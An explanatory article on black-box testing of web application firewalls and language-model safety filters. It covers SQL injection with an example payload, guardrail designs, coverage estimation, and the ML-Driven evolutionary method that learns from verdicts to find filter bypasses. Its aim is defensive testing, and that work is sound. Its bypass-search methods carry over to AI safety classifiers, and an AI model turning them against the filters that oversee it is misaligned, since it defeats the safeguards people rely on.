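# Coverage-guided black-box testing of language-model filters, and what it borrows from web application firewall testing

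## What are web application firewalls and language-model filters, and what is a black-box test?

A web application firewall (WAF) is a program that inspects each request before it reaches a website and blocks those it classifies as attacks. A language-model filter does a similar job for a product built on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. It reads what a user sends to the model, or what the model returns, and blocks text it classifies as harmful.

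Web application firewalls and language-model filters both take in a string and return a verdict to block it or let it through. Firewall testers have published methods that group attack strings, learn from each verdict and search for strings that get through. Can those methods also test filters that judge ordinary language? If a tester sees only the verdicts, what would it mean to have covered such a filter?

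### What a firewall blocks

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. The website's code often builds the query by joining fixed text to whatever the visitor typed. Appelt, Nguyen and colleagues, in *A Machine Learning-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Testing Web Application Firewalls*, give a hotel search as an example. The code places the visitor's choice of country between two quotation marks:

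`select * from hotelList where country='France'`

An attacker types `' or 1=1 --` in place of a country, and the database receives this:

`select * from hotelList where country='' or 1=1 --'`

The attacker's quotation mark closes the country field early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every row meets the condition. The two hyphens open a comment, so the database ignores the leftover quotation mark and returns the whole table. This attack is called SQL injection, and the string that carries it is the payload. The same method works on tables of customers and passwords. In cross-site scripting, the other attack that firewall testers study most, the attacker plants a script in a web page. The browser of anyone who opens the page runs the script, which can send the visitor's cookies to the attacker (Amouei, Rezvani and Fateh, *RAT*, 2023).

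Both attacks are old and still common. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second.

The proper fix for either is in the application's code, not a firewall. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for SQL injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, advises programmers to use parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's input separate from the command so that the input cannot become a command. It recommends a firewall when someone else controls the code and the owner cannot fix it, as an emergency measure during repairs, or as an extra layer of defence. MITRE rates a firewall's effectiveness as moderate.

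### Written rules and learned scores

*Web Application Firewall*, from the web security foundation OWASP, describes a WAF as something that applies a set of rules to the traffic between a browser and a website. That definition fits the rule-based WAF, which compares each request with a deny-list of written patterns and blocks any request that matches. The patterns are typically regular expressions, a compact notation for describing strings. Appelt and colleagues show a regular expression for the marks that open a comment in SQL, such as the two hyphens in the hotel payload. Attackers use those marks frequently, but people looking for hotels hardly ever do. Few owners need to write all their rules from scratch, because OWASP CRS offers a free, open-source collection, described in its *CRS Documentation*, that works with ModSecurity, a popular open-source firewall, and with compatible products.

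A learned WAF uses a trained classifier instead. Cloudflare's documentation page *WAF attack score* describes one in its commercial firewall that scores each request from 1 (almost certainly malicious) to 99 (likely clean). The owner sets a threshold, and the firewall blocks requests that score at or below it. The classifier is there to catch known payloads that an attacker has altered enough to avoid every written pattern but that still resemble past attacks.

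Classifiers and pattern rules often work together. According to Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026), the company runs its classifier in front of its pattern rules. It also applies a similar scoring method to prompts sent to AI products, rating how closely each prompt resembles an attack instead of checking it against a list of known bad prompts. So at least one vendor builds web application firewalls and language-model filters on the same principle. The same tests may still not suit both, because a testing method also depends on what the attack strings look like and how a tester can tell that an attack worked.

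### How a language model is guarded

Developers can stop a harmful exchange with a language model at several points. An input filter checks the user's message before the model receives it. Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests. An output filter checks the reply before or while the user reads it. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which compares 33 filtering systems from 17 developers, treats output filters as the safeguard for when the model's own refusals fail. It also includes detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. A jailbreak detector looks for signs of such an attempt, whereas an ordinary input filter looks for a harmful request.

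Like a firewall, the filter can be a set of written rules or a learned model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these guardrails, sorts them into those based on rules, those that use a statistical model or classifier, and those that use another language model to analyse the text.

What a filter can catch depends on which part of the conversation it receives. An input filter receives only the request, so it must estimate whether the answer will be harmful. The model also receives the request and may refuse it, but refusal is a behavior learned in training, not a separate check. An output filter receives the reply and, in the simplest design, nothing else.

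*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the AI company Anthropic that combines an input filter with an output filter. Because chatbots show a reply while the model is still writing it, the output filter estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply midway, but it cannot take back the words the user has already seen.

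A reply that looks innocent alone can be harmful as an answer to a particular question. For that reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced an exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's successor to that system. It checks the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches together with the conversation that led to it. Running a capable classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so they put a lighter one in front, which in one version sent about a tenth of the traffic on to the more accurate one. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that works on the numbers the guarded model computes as it runs instead of on the text. An outside tester still submits text and receives a verdict.

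Firewall makers have taken a similar step. Cloudflare (2026) announced in October that its firewall can now match a request with the website's response, which helps find successful attacks and data leaks that inspecting the request alone can miss.

### Missed attacks and blocked innocents

Either type of filter can err by letting an attack through or by blocking a harmless input. Testers measure the first error with the detection rate, the share of harmful inputs that the filter blocks, and the second with the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. They need to consider both rates together, because a filter that blocked everything would have a perfect detection rate.

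For example, a rule against single quotation marks would have stopped the attack on the hotel search, but it would also block the name O'Reilly, because the apostrophe is the same character. MITRE uses that name to show why a website cannot simply forbid or delete the character.

The makers of rule sets leave this trade-off to the owner. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes four settings, each of which adds rules to the level below. Level 1 hardly ever raises a false alarm. Level 4 detects almost every possible attack but flags a lot of legitimate traffic, and the owner may need many weeks to write the exceptions that make it usable. According to the documentation, an owner who skips this work may end up switching the rules off altogether. The owner of a learned WAF makes the same choice by setting a score threshold. Cloudflare recommends starting by blocking requests that score 20 or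 less and advises against blocking everything below 50, because requests scoring from 21 to 50 can be legitimate.

For language models, the difficult innocent cases are questions that share a subject with a harmful one. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on examples generated from written rules about what to restrict and what to permit. One set of rules restricts the purification of controlled chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. They found that spelling out what is permitted was essential to keeping needless refusals down. Their system raised the share of refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260. For Cunningham and colleagues' newer system, the figure was 0.05%, or one in 2,000. These figures include everything the filters stopped, some of it presumably rightly, so they are not exact false-positive rates. But if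 nearly all real traffic is innocent, most of the requests they stopped were probably false alarms.

Adding a layer tends to reduce missed attacks but increase wrongful blocks. A harmful exchange has to get past the input filter, the model's refusals and the output filter, so another layer may catch what one misses. An innocent user, however, is blocked if any one of them is wrongly triggered. A test of a single layer therefore gives an incomplete picture of both errors.

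### Testing from the outside

In a black-box test, the tester sends inputs and sees the filter's verdict on each one, blocked or passed, but not its rules, code or weights (the learned numbers inside a trained classifier). SecureIQLab's *2024 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Report* (2024), a testing laboratory's assessment of Cloudflare's commercial product, likewise uses the term to mean that the tester does not know the internal structure of the code. Even if the filter computes a score from 1 to 99, the tester learns only whether the score is above or below the threshold. A harmful input that the filter lets through is called a bypass.

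A verdict of "passed" does not prove that an attack succeeded. A garbled SQL payload might pass a firewall because it no longer does anything. A test therefore needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the attempt worked. For SQL injection the database can serve as one, since it either returns the whole table or does not. For language models Wang and colleagues write the condition for success as follows:

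Assess(filter, X) = allow and JUDGE(R, G) = True

Here X is the text that the filter inspects, either the prompt or the reply, R is the model's reply, G is the harmful goal, and JUDGE is a classifier that determines whether R fulfils G. An attack succeeds only if the filter allows X and JUDGE classifies R as fulfilling G. If the filter allows a prompt and the model refuses it, the filter has made an error but the attacker has gained nothing. The survey therefore distinguishes the share of attempts that get past the filter from the share that also draw a harmful answer from the model.

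JUDGE is a less reliable oracle than a database. Sharma and colleagues had a language model list the points expected in a reply to each test question, then awarded marks for the points that appeared. They reported results under two standards. One required half the detail an unrestricted model would give and the other required a similar level of detail, so the same reply can count as a success under the first and a failure under the second.

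An outside tester of a guarded language model also may not know whether a refusal came from the filter or the model. When a filter blocks a reply, the user commonly receives a polite refusal in its place, which can look much like a refusal by the model itself. The owner can avoid this problem by sending text directly to the filter.

### Why owners test their own filters this way

The owner of a filter could in principle open it up but may still choose to test it from the outside, partly because a learned filter has no rules to read and reading a firewall's rules does not tell the owner enough. Appelt and colleagues observe that firewall rules grow complex as attacks do, until people struggle to maintain and test them by hand. Rules also interact. In the CRS collection, each rule that matches adds to a score, and the firewall blocks a request whose score reaches a threshold. OWASP CRS gives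 the example of an attack on mail servers that a single planned rule would detect, for a score of no more than 5. If the owner had set the threshold at 10, the firewall would never block that attack, even though the rule worked.

The other reason is that many filters are closed, so white-box testing, which works from the source code, is often impossible with a product bought from another company. Another approach derives tests from a formal model of the security policy, but Appelt and colleagues note that such models are rarely available. They tried their own black-box method on ModSecurity and on a proprietary firewall that protects a financial institution. Reviews of earlier black-box tools found that they missed many vulnerabilities, as both Appelt and colleagues and Amouei and colleagues acknowledge. The newer methods are designed to find more vulnerabilities with the same limited information.

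Outside testing can also find faults that studying the filter alone would not reveal. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their system (a practice called red-teaming), and one report at first appeared to show that an attack had defeated it completely. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the flag.

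Cloudflare tests its own firewall by sending requests and observing which ones are blocked, even though it has full access to the firewall. *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026) describes a tester that adapted each request according to earlier results. Cloudflare ran it on an authorised staging site, a copy kept for trials, in six categories of attack, and found gaps in detection that it considered worth fixing.

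All such tests run under a query budget, the number of requests that the tester may send. Attack strings vary so widely that Amouei and colleagues call a brute-force search infeasible, and bypasses can be rare among the candidates when the firewall is well configured. They compared their method with one rival by the number of bypasses each found within a fixed number of requests, and with two others by the number of blocked attempts before the first bypass. On one firewall with massive vulnerabilities, a rival method reached its first bypass about 39% sooner than theirs, although theirs was faster on well-configured firewalls. Which measure is better depends on the purpose of the test. An owner who wants to repair a filter has more use for the number of bypasses found, because a single bypass is little evidence of how many others there are.

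## What does coverage mean when the tester cannot see inside the filter?

Suppose a tester sends 10,000 attacks to a filter and three get through. The owner will want to know how much of the filter those attacks exercised. Testers answer such questions with coverage, the share of a stated space that a set of tests has reached. For an ordinary program, the space is usually the code, counted in lines or in branches, the points where the input determines what the program does next. Tools can record coverage while the program runs, and some use the record to choose the next input.

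### How a fuzzer uses coverage

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to see which make it crash or misbehave. Many fuzzers start from a few ordinary inputs, called seeds, and mutate them by deleting a character, inserting one or flipping a bit. A coverage-guided fuzzer also tracks which code each mutated input reaches, and keeps any input that reaches new code as another seed. *The afl-fuzz approach* summarises how American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a widely used fuzzer, does this. AFL takes an input from its queue, trims it as far as it can without changing how the program behaves, and mutates the result many times. It adds any mutant that causes a new transition in the program's code to the queue, then moves on to the next input.

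*Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, shows what the feedback adds. Its toy program crashes only on an input that begins with "bad!", and it checks those four characters one at a time, stopping at the first wrong one. A fuzzer without feedback started from the seed "good" and tried 30,000 inputs, but never got past the second check. A coverage-guided fuzzer tried the same number in almost the same time and reached the fourth. It kept "bo" because the b led to the second check, then "baof", then "bad4u", which is one wrong character away from the crash. The fuzzer without feedback also produced "bo" but did not keep it, so it had to make every correct change to "good" at once.

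A fuzzer needs instrumentation, extra code that reports from inside the program, to find out which code an input reached. AFL inserts a few instructions after every conditional jump to identify the branch and count roughly how often the program takes it. It can also run an unmodified program inside a virtual machine and collect the information there. Either way, the tester needs a copy of the program. Someone who tests another company's firewall over the internet has no copy and gets back only a verdict. Ordinary code coverage would reveal little about a learned filter even to its owner, because a neural network runs much the same instructions whatever text it receives.

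### Stand-ins for code coverage

Fuzzers without instrumentation rely on the structure of their inputs and on states they can observe from outside, according to *Execution Divergence Graphs* (2026). A black-box tester can therefore measure coverage of inputs or outputs.

For inputs, the usual tool is a grammar, a set of rules that describes every string of a certain form. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, give a small one for sums such as 3+4+1. With all ten digits written in, it reads:

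`E → D Es`

`Es → + D Es | nothing`

`D → 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9`

A sum (E) is a digit followed by a remainder (Es), which is either empty or a plus sign, a digit and another remainder. The Fuzzing Book's *Grammar Coverage* describes a fuzzer that tries to use every alternative in a grammar at least once. The grammar for sums has 13 alternatives, and the single string 0+1+2+3+4+5+6+7+8+9 uses them all. That one test reaches 100% coverage and would give one verdict from a filter.

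*Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025) uses a finer measure, k-path coverage, which counts chains of k symbols from the grammar. Full coverage at k = 1 requires each symbol to appear somewhere. At k = 3, in a grammar for sums, it requires each digit to appear both as the first term and as a later term, which takes at least ten strings because a sum has only one first term. In real programs that parse structured input, higher k-path coverage tends to go with higher code coverage, so it is a reasonable proxy for it. But a learned filter may have no such parsing code.

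A grammar also keeps mutated inputs well formed, so the program does not reject them immediately. *Mutational grammar fuzzing* (2026), from Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, credits this technique with finding complex bugs in web browsers. When the technique is coverage-guided, the fuzzer still chooses which samples to keep by measuring the code they reach. A black-box tester can use a grammar but cannot measure which code the inputs reach.

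A tester without a grammar can use a corpus, a fixed collection of known attacks, and count the share of its entries or attack types that the tests have included. Red-teamers of language models often use a grid of risks and styles for the same purpose. But covering all of a grammar, corpus or grid gives no evidence about attacks that its author left out. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about code in *Reachable Coverage*, where they note that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code outside its search space. Covering the inputs also doesn't show how many different things the filter did with them, because ten thousand varied payloads may all have triggered the same broad rule.

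Coverage of outputs addresses that second gap. Snipuzz, a fuzzer for internet-connected devices that *Execution Divergence Graphs* cites, uses the device's responses to infer which snippets of a message matter, and mutates the message accordingly. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* includes the target's possible responses in the grammar itself. For SMTP, the protocol that mail servers use, full coverage at k = 1 therefore requires the tests to include both a success and a rejection for every command. A tester can always measure this coverage but cannot always achieve it, because the tester does not control the system that responds. The same limit applies to filters, since the tester chooses only the string to submit.

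A filter's verdict also has only two values, so if "blocked" and "passed" are the only behaviours that count, two tests can cover everything. To get a useful measure, the tester must sort results more finely, for instance by attack type and verdict together, or by what the website or model returned afterwards. Firewall testers also use path conditions, which they infer from the fragments in blocked and passed payloads. None of these methods reveals differences inside the filter that do not change the outputs. For example, if two rules would each block a payload, the tester sees only one block and cannot tell that the payload would still be blocked if the owner deleted one of the rules.

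### Testing as species discovery

A tester can count the kinds of behaviour seen so far, but usually nobody knows how many kinds there are. Ecologists have the same difficulty. In one survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects, spiders and other arthropods from less than half a hectare of rainforest. They found 6,144 species and had to estimate how many they had missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed treating software testing as the same kind of survey, with each test input as a collected animal and the behaviour it triggers as its species.

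The tester decides what counts as a species. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, a companion paper on open problems, lists newly reached code, crashes, leaks of sensitive information and any other discrete property of a program's behaviour. The tester does not have to look inside the program if they have some way to sort the results.

The quantity of most interest is the discovery probability, the chance that the next test shows a kind of behaviour not seen before. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to estimate it while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War:

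discovery probability ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests the formula on a simplified version of the original problem, in which each message has a three-letter key and some keys are much more common than others. After 2,000 simulated messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, so the estimate was 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

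The number of kinds seen exactly once in n tests, f₁, helps estimate the chance that the next test reveals a new kind. A kind that turns up with probability p on each test has probability n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ of appearing exactly once in n tests, so on average it contributes p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to f₁/n. The chance that it stays hidden for n tests and then appears on the next one is p × (1 − p)ⁿ. The two expressions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for a rare kind. Adding them up over all kinds shows that the estimate f₁/n is, on average, slightly above the true value. The tester can calculate it without knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

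Suppose a tester has run 10,000 tests on a filter and seen 8 kinds of behaviour exactly once. The estimated chance that the next test shows a new kind is 8/10,000, or 0.08%. The average wait for a new kind is the reciprocal, about 1,250 tests, but there is a 37% chance that 1,250 more tests show nothing new. If the query budget allows only 500 more tests, the chance of seeing at least one new kind is about one in three.

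A related formula from ecology, by Anne Chao, estimates how many kinds remain unseen. It divides the square of f₁ by twice the number of kinds that have appeared exactly twice. If 4 kinds had appeared exactly twice in this example, the estimate would be 64/8, or 8 unseen kinds. Böhme advises reading such an estimate as a lower bound, since whole clusters of species may live in areas the survey didn't cover.

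In his own demonstration, he ran AFL on an image-decoding library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths through the code, of which 447 had occurred only once. That gives an estimated discovery probability of one new path per 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to one per 1.3 million. AFL's own display gave the opposite impression, because the time it showed since the last new path was almost 18 minutes at the first reading and 31 seconds at the second.

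If no test has yet revealed a fault, any fault the next test reveals will be a new kind of behaviour. The chance of revealing one therefore cannot exceed the discovery probability. For a filter, the fault is a bypass, and once the tester has found some bypasses, the limit applies only to new kinds of bypass. The limit is often very loose, because most new behaviour is harmless. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) compared the Good-Turing estimate with the measured chance of finding a bug in four programs. The average error ranged from 124 to more than 3,500 times the true risk.

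Part of that error arises when one test can belong to several kinds at once. One run of a program touches many lines of code, and each line can count as a species. In an example from Lee and Böhme, the first test touches 23 lines, so f₁ is 23 and n is 1, and the formula gives a "probability" of 23. They instead count the tests that touch at least one line no other test has touched, and divide that by n, so the result cannot exceed 1. Across eight programs fuzzed without feedback, their version's median error was one-fifth of the original formula's.

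The estimate also depends on how finely the tester sorts. If every distinct string counts as its own kind, 10,000 different strings give an estimate of 100%. If only the two verdicts count, the estimate drops to zero once each has appeared twice. Neither estimate is useful to the owner, though both are correct. Sorting is also prone to error. Böhme cites a study in which experts judged whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee and were right only about 60% of the time. A judge model that mistakes a harmful reply for a harmless one may count a new kind of bypass as a kind already seen, which makes the estimate too low.

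### When the search changes the odds

The derivation above assumes that p for each kind stays the same across all tests. A filter can behave randomly and still meet this assumption, as long as its odds are fixed. The assumption fails if the filter changes between tests, for instance because the vendor updates it or because it flags the tester's account as suspicious and starts treating it differently.

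A guided search breaks the assumption by design, because keeping an input as a seed makes similar inputs more likely. Suppose one kind of bypass had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each of the first 10,000 tests, and the search then found a seed that raised the chance to one in a hundred. The bypass has almost certainly not appeared yet, so it adds nothing to f₁, but its chance of appearing on the next test is more than twelve times the 0.08% in the example. Researchers call this error adaptive bias.

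Böhme writes that black-box fuzzers have no adaptive bias, but by "black-box" he means fuzzers that ignore the results of earlier tests. His claim does not cover a firewall tester that learns from each verdict, because the tester's sampling shifts as it learns, even though it cannot see inside the filter.

In 2018 Böhme expected the bias to fade as discoveries became rarer, because the fuzzer would then rarely add seeds. His run on an image library shows that early results can mislead. Shortly before the six-hour mark, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, but it then surged and had reached 5,392 after a week. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that estimators made for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in guided campaigns. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed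 to run orders of magnitude longer.

The existing corrections are rough. Lee and Böhme tried three estimators designed for guided fuzzing on eight programs, for 24 hours each. One was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and typically by a factor of about 2,600. The other two, which average separate estimates for each seed, were too high, which is the safer error, typically by factors of about 70 and 33. Attanayake and colleagues have registered a plan to test whether estimates of the total reachable code become reliable when the number of kinds seen exactly once falls to the number seen exactly twice. They will run the same fuzzer with its feedback on and off, and also use artificial programs whose reachable code they know in advance. They had no results to report in February 2026.

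These campaigns use millions of inputs. A filter tester limited to a few thousand requests will probably stop while the search is still adapting, when the bias is greatest. The plain estimate is still sound for tests from a fixed generator, but then it applies to that generator, not to the guided search.

### Whose next test?

Even when the sampling never changes, the estimate applies only to the next test from the same source. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 times at random from a list of 100 strings. Each string comes up about 100 times, no behaviour appears just once, and the estimate is zero. That is correct for the list, because another draw will almost certainly show nothing new. But an attacker can send strings that aren't on the list, and the estimate doesn't cover those.

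Böhme acknowledges that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. He compares the hidden regions of a program to Madagascar, whose rainforest has many species found nowhere else. A worldwide survey of rainforests that skipped the island would miss all of those species. An attacker who knows of such a region can target it directly, however rarely the tester's random inputs would reach it.

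In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (July 2026), Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the same formula to a trial with real users, after which a developer must decide whether to release a program. They treat each encounter with a defect as one draw from the user population. The number of defects encountered exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters, estimates the chance that the next encounter involves a defect the trial missed.

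They call this an upper bound and argue for it using an imaginary urn. Each defect that occurred at least twice gets its own fixed probability. Defects that occurred once all go into a group of infinitely many defects, each so rare that it never repeats. The data are most probable when the group's total probability is f₁/n. Some defects that occurred once are ordinary ones that happened not to recur, so assigning them all to this group tends to overstate the risk.

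The word "tends" matters. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects, the average estimate was never below the average true risk, but individual samples often were:

| Encounters | Average estimate | Average true risk | Samples in which the estimate was at least the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

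A developer with 25 encounters would therefore have underestimated the true risk almost half the time. For a guarantee about a single trial, a developer would need inequalities that allow for this sampling error, and Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point to existing ones. They tested the bound only on simulated populations. Automatic crash reports would be a better source of real data than public bug archives, which are unsuitable because the formula depends on how often each defect is met, and people usually file a defect only once however many users have met it.

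For a filter, the larger obstacle is weighting defects by how many users they threaten, because attackers search for defects deliberately. A bypass that ordinary users would almost never trigger can be as useful to an attacker as a common one. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that ten defects in an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one defect on the sign-in screen, which is true of people who stumble on defects.

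## How can a tester learn from nothing but "blocked" and "passed"?

A guided search requires a way to tell which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding. Coverage-guided fuzzers use instrumentation for this, but a firewall tester who sees only that two payloads were blocked cannot make the comparison.

### Why the search has nothing to climb

Search-based testing treats the choice of a test as an optimisation problem. A fitness function gives each input a score, and the search keeps the changes that improve it. A tester who has the code can use branch distance, which measures how far an input is from making the program take a particular branch. Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025), in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, illustrate it with a program that takes one branch only if x equals 42:

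d(x) = |x − 42|

An input of 100 scores 58 and an input of 90 scores 48, so the search keeps 90 and tries lower inputs until it reaches 42.

Now suppose the program reports only whether x equals 42. Inputs of 41 and 100 both return "false", so a search can't use the results to choose between them. Researchers call this the flag problem, after flags, which are variables that hold only true or false. The landscape of scores is a plateau with one spike. According to *FlagRemover* (2011), guided search then becomes random testing. The problem is common in ordinary software too. In tests of 23 web services, Sahin and colleagues found that plateaus dominated the landscapes and that flags were a main cause.

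A developer can often fix this by rewriting the code to return a distance. *Advanced White-Box Heuristics for Search-Based Fuzzing of REST APIs* (2023) gives the example of a check for whether the input equals "Hello", which by default doesn't show whether an input is getting closer to a match. Someone testing a firewall from outside can't rewrite it and sees only whether each input was blocked or passed. Appelt and colleagues also point out that nobody knows in advance where a firewall's holes are, so the tester couldn't define the distance to one.

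Firewalls are easier to test than the program with the number 42 in one respect. *SHIFT* (2026) uses "needle in a haystack" for a landscape that is almost entirely flat, with a single narrow region leading to the solution. A firewall, by contrast, usually has many bypasses, which tend to share parts. One verdict gives no direction, but a tester with thousands of verdicts can look for fragments that appear often in passed payloads and rarely in blocked ones.

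### Cutting attacks into slices

*Behind an application firewall, are we safe from SQL injection attacks?* (Appelt, Nguyen and Briand, 2015) presents a tester that uses machine learning in this way. Appelt and colleagues later extended the method, which they call ML-Driven.

The method starts from a grammar, a set of rules that generate attacks. The rules are based on known SQL injections collected from research papers, OWASP and SqlMap, a widely used attack tool. Some of these attacks make a condition always true or always false, as in the hotel example. Others add the results of a second query to the first, or append a separate command. The grammar also distinguishes between input that the website will place where a number belongs, inside single quotation marks, or inside double quotation marks. It can generate a large number of attacks, but the number is finite because the grammar contains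 no loops.

A derivation tree records which rules produced an attack. For a payload like `' or 1=1 --`, the tree would first split into the quotation mark, a space, the attack proper and the comment marks. The attack proper would split into `or` and `1=1`, and `1=1` would split again into single characters. Appelt and colleagues call any branch that covers only part of the payload a slice, and ML-Driven learns from these slices. Because a slice can contain smaller slices, the learner can pick out either all of `1=1` or just the equals sign. Their example, a similar attack, yields 12 distinct slices.

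### From verdicts to path conditions

Each attack becomes a row of ones and zeros that records which slices it contains, followed by the firewall's verdict. Appelt and colleagues illustrate this with three tests and five slices:

| Test | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | blocked |
| t2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | blocked |
| t3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | passed |

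From such a table, a standard algorithm builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Their tree first asks whether s3 is present, and if it is not, asks about s5:

- s3 = 1: blocked
- s3 = 0 and s5 = 1: passed
- s3 = 0 and s5 = 0: blocked

Each line is a path condition, a combination of present and absent slices that the tree associates with a verdict. Test t3 passed, and its path condition is that s3 is absent and s5 is present. Slice s4 appears in no condition. On its own, it could not distinguish blocked tests from passed ones, because it occurs in both a blocked test and a passed one.

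A tree that split only on s1 would fit these three tests equally well, because both blocked tests contain s1 and the passed test does not. (Appelt and colleagues give s1 = 1 as the path condition for t2 in a later example, which matches this simpler tree, not the one they drew.) A path condition is therefore a guess about what triggers the firewall. It may include a fragment that merely tends to appear alongside the real cause, and only further tests can distinguish the two.

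Decision trees can represent combinations, such as a fragment that the firewall blocks only when another fragment is also present. Appelt and colleagues contrast this with XSS Analyzer, an earlier tester for cross-site scripting, which learns about fragments one at a time. It splits an attack into pieces and sends each one separately, which takes many requests. ML-Driven learns only from whole attacks it has already sent.

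### The evolutionary loop

The tree gives the search the slope that the verdicts lack, because it can estimate the probability that an attack will pass before the tester sends it. ML-Driven uses that estimate as its fitness function, in a loop:

1. Generate random attacks from the grammar, send them and record the verdicts.
2. Train the tree on the results.
3. Rank the attacks by their estimated probability of passing, and choose the best as parents.
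4. Make new attacks by replacing one slice of a parent with an alternative that the grammar allows.
5. Send the new attacks, add their verdicts to the training data and retrain the tree.
6. Keep the 500 attacks with the highest estimates, from old and new together, and return to step 3.

A replacement must respect the parent's path condition. In a child of t3, for example, ML-Driven could exchange s4 for another slice, but it would keep s5 and would not add s3. The child therefore keeps the features that the tree associates with the bypass and differs elsewhere. If the firewall blocks many such children, the tree was wrong about those features, and the retrained tree will probably test for different slices.

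Unlike many evolutionary algorithms, ML-Driven does not combine parts of two parents, because the two attacks may come from incompatible rules. For example, joining half of an attack written for a number field to half of one written for quoted text would usually produce invalid SQL.

In *DaNuoYi*, Li, Yang and Visser (2022) describe the same lack of information in pass-or-fail verdicts and also train classifiers to estimate the chance of a bypass. They use a separate neural network for each of six types of injection, and each network processes a payload much like a sentence. Their SQL grammar derives from ML-Driven's. Other models translate promising attacks of one type into another. On three open-source firewalls, the tool generated up to 5.78 times as many bypasses as the grammars alone, and up to 3.8 times as many as versions that handled one type at a time.

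### Broad, deep and adaptive search

Each round of ML-Driven produces 4,000 new attacks, and the tester has to decide how many parent attacks to make them from. The deep variant makes up to 100 children from each parent, so it uses about 40 parents. The broad variant makes up to 10 from each and uses about 400.

Early in a run, few attacks have a high estimated chance of passing. The deep variant concentrates on those few, while the broad one also uses requests on unpromising parents. Later there are many good parents, but the deep variant leaves most of them unexplored. On ModSecurity, the deep variant was ahead at 35 minutes, the two were level between 70 and 105 minutes, and the broad one was ahead from 140 minutes on.

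The adaptive variant takes every attack with an estimated chance of at least about 80% as a parent and shares out the new attacks in proportion:

children of t = P(t) / (sum of P over all parents) × 4,000

Here P(t) is the estimated probability that attack t will pass. If all parents are equally promising, each gets 100 children when there are 40 parents, as in the deep variant, and 10 when there are 400, as in the broad one. Since every parent scores between 80% and 100%, none can receive more than 1.25 times as many children as another. The allocation therefore adapts mainly to the number of parents and only slightly to differences in their scores.

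### What ML-Driven found

Appelt and colleagues compared the three variants against random generation from the same grammar. They ran every method ten times on each input field, or parameter, and counted the distinct attacks that passed.

Appelt and colleagues tested ModSecurity with the OWASP rules on nine parameters of three web applications, for 175 minutes each. The adaptive variant found about 1,000 bypasses per parameter, and all three variants found roughly ten times as many as random generation. The researchers confirmed by watching the database that bypasses could exploit real weaknesses in two of the three applications.

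For the financial institution's proprietary firewall, they tested a copy of its filtering configuration in front of a mock application, so they could not check whether the attacks that passed would have worked. Of 75 parameters, 29 yielded bypasses. The other 46 accepted only strictly formatted input, such as a card number of 16 to 19 digits, which left no room for an attack. Random generation also found bypasses for all 29, so machine learning added bypasses but no newly vulnerable parameter. Its advantage was also much smaller than on ModSecurity:

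| Maximum input length | Parameters | Result after 500 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 characters | 2 | Random generation found about 40 bypasses, the learning variants about 30 |
| 16 characters | 7 | Adaptive variant found 25% more than the broad variant, the next best |
| 25 characters | 8 | Adaptive variant found 30% more than random generation, the next best |
| 35 characters | 12 | Adaptive variant found less than 10% more than an earlier variant |

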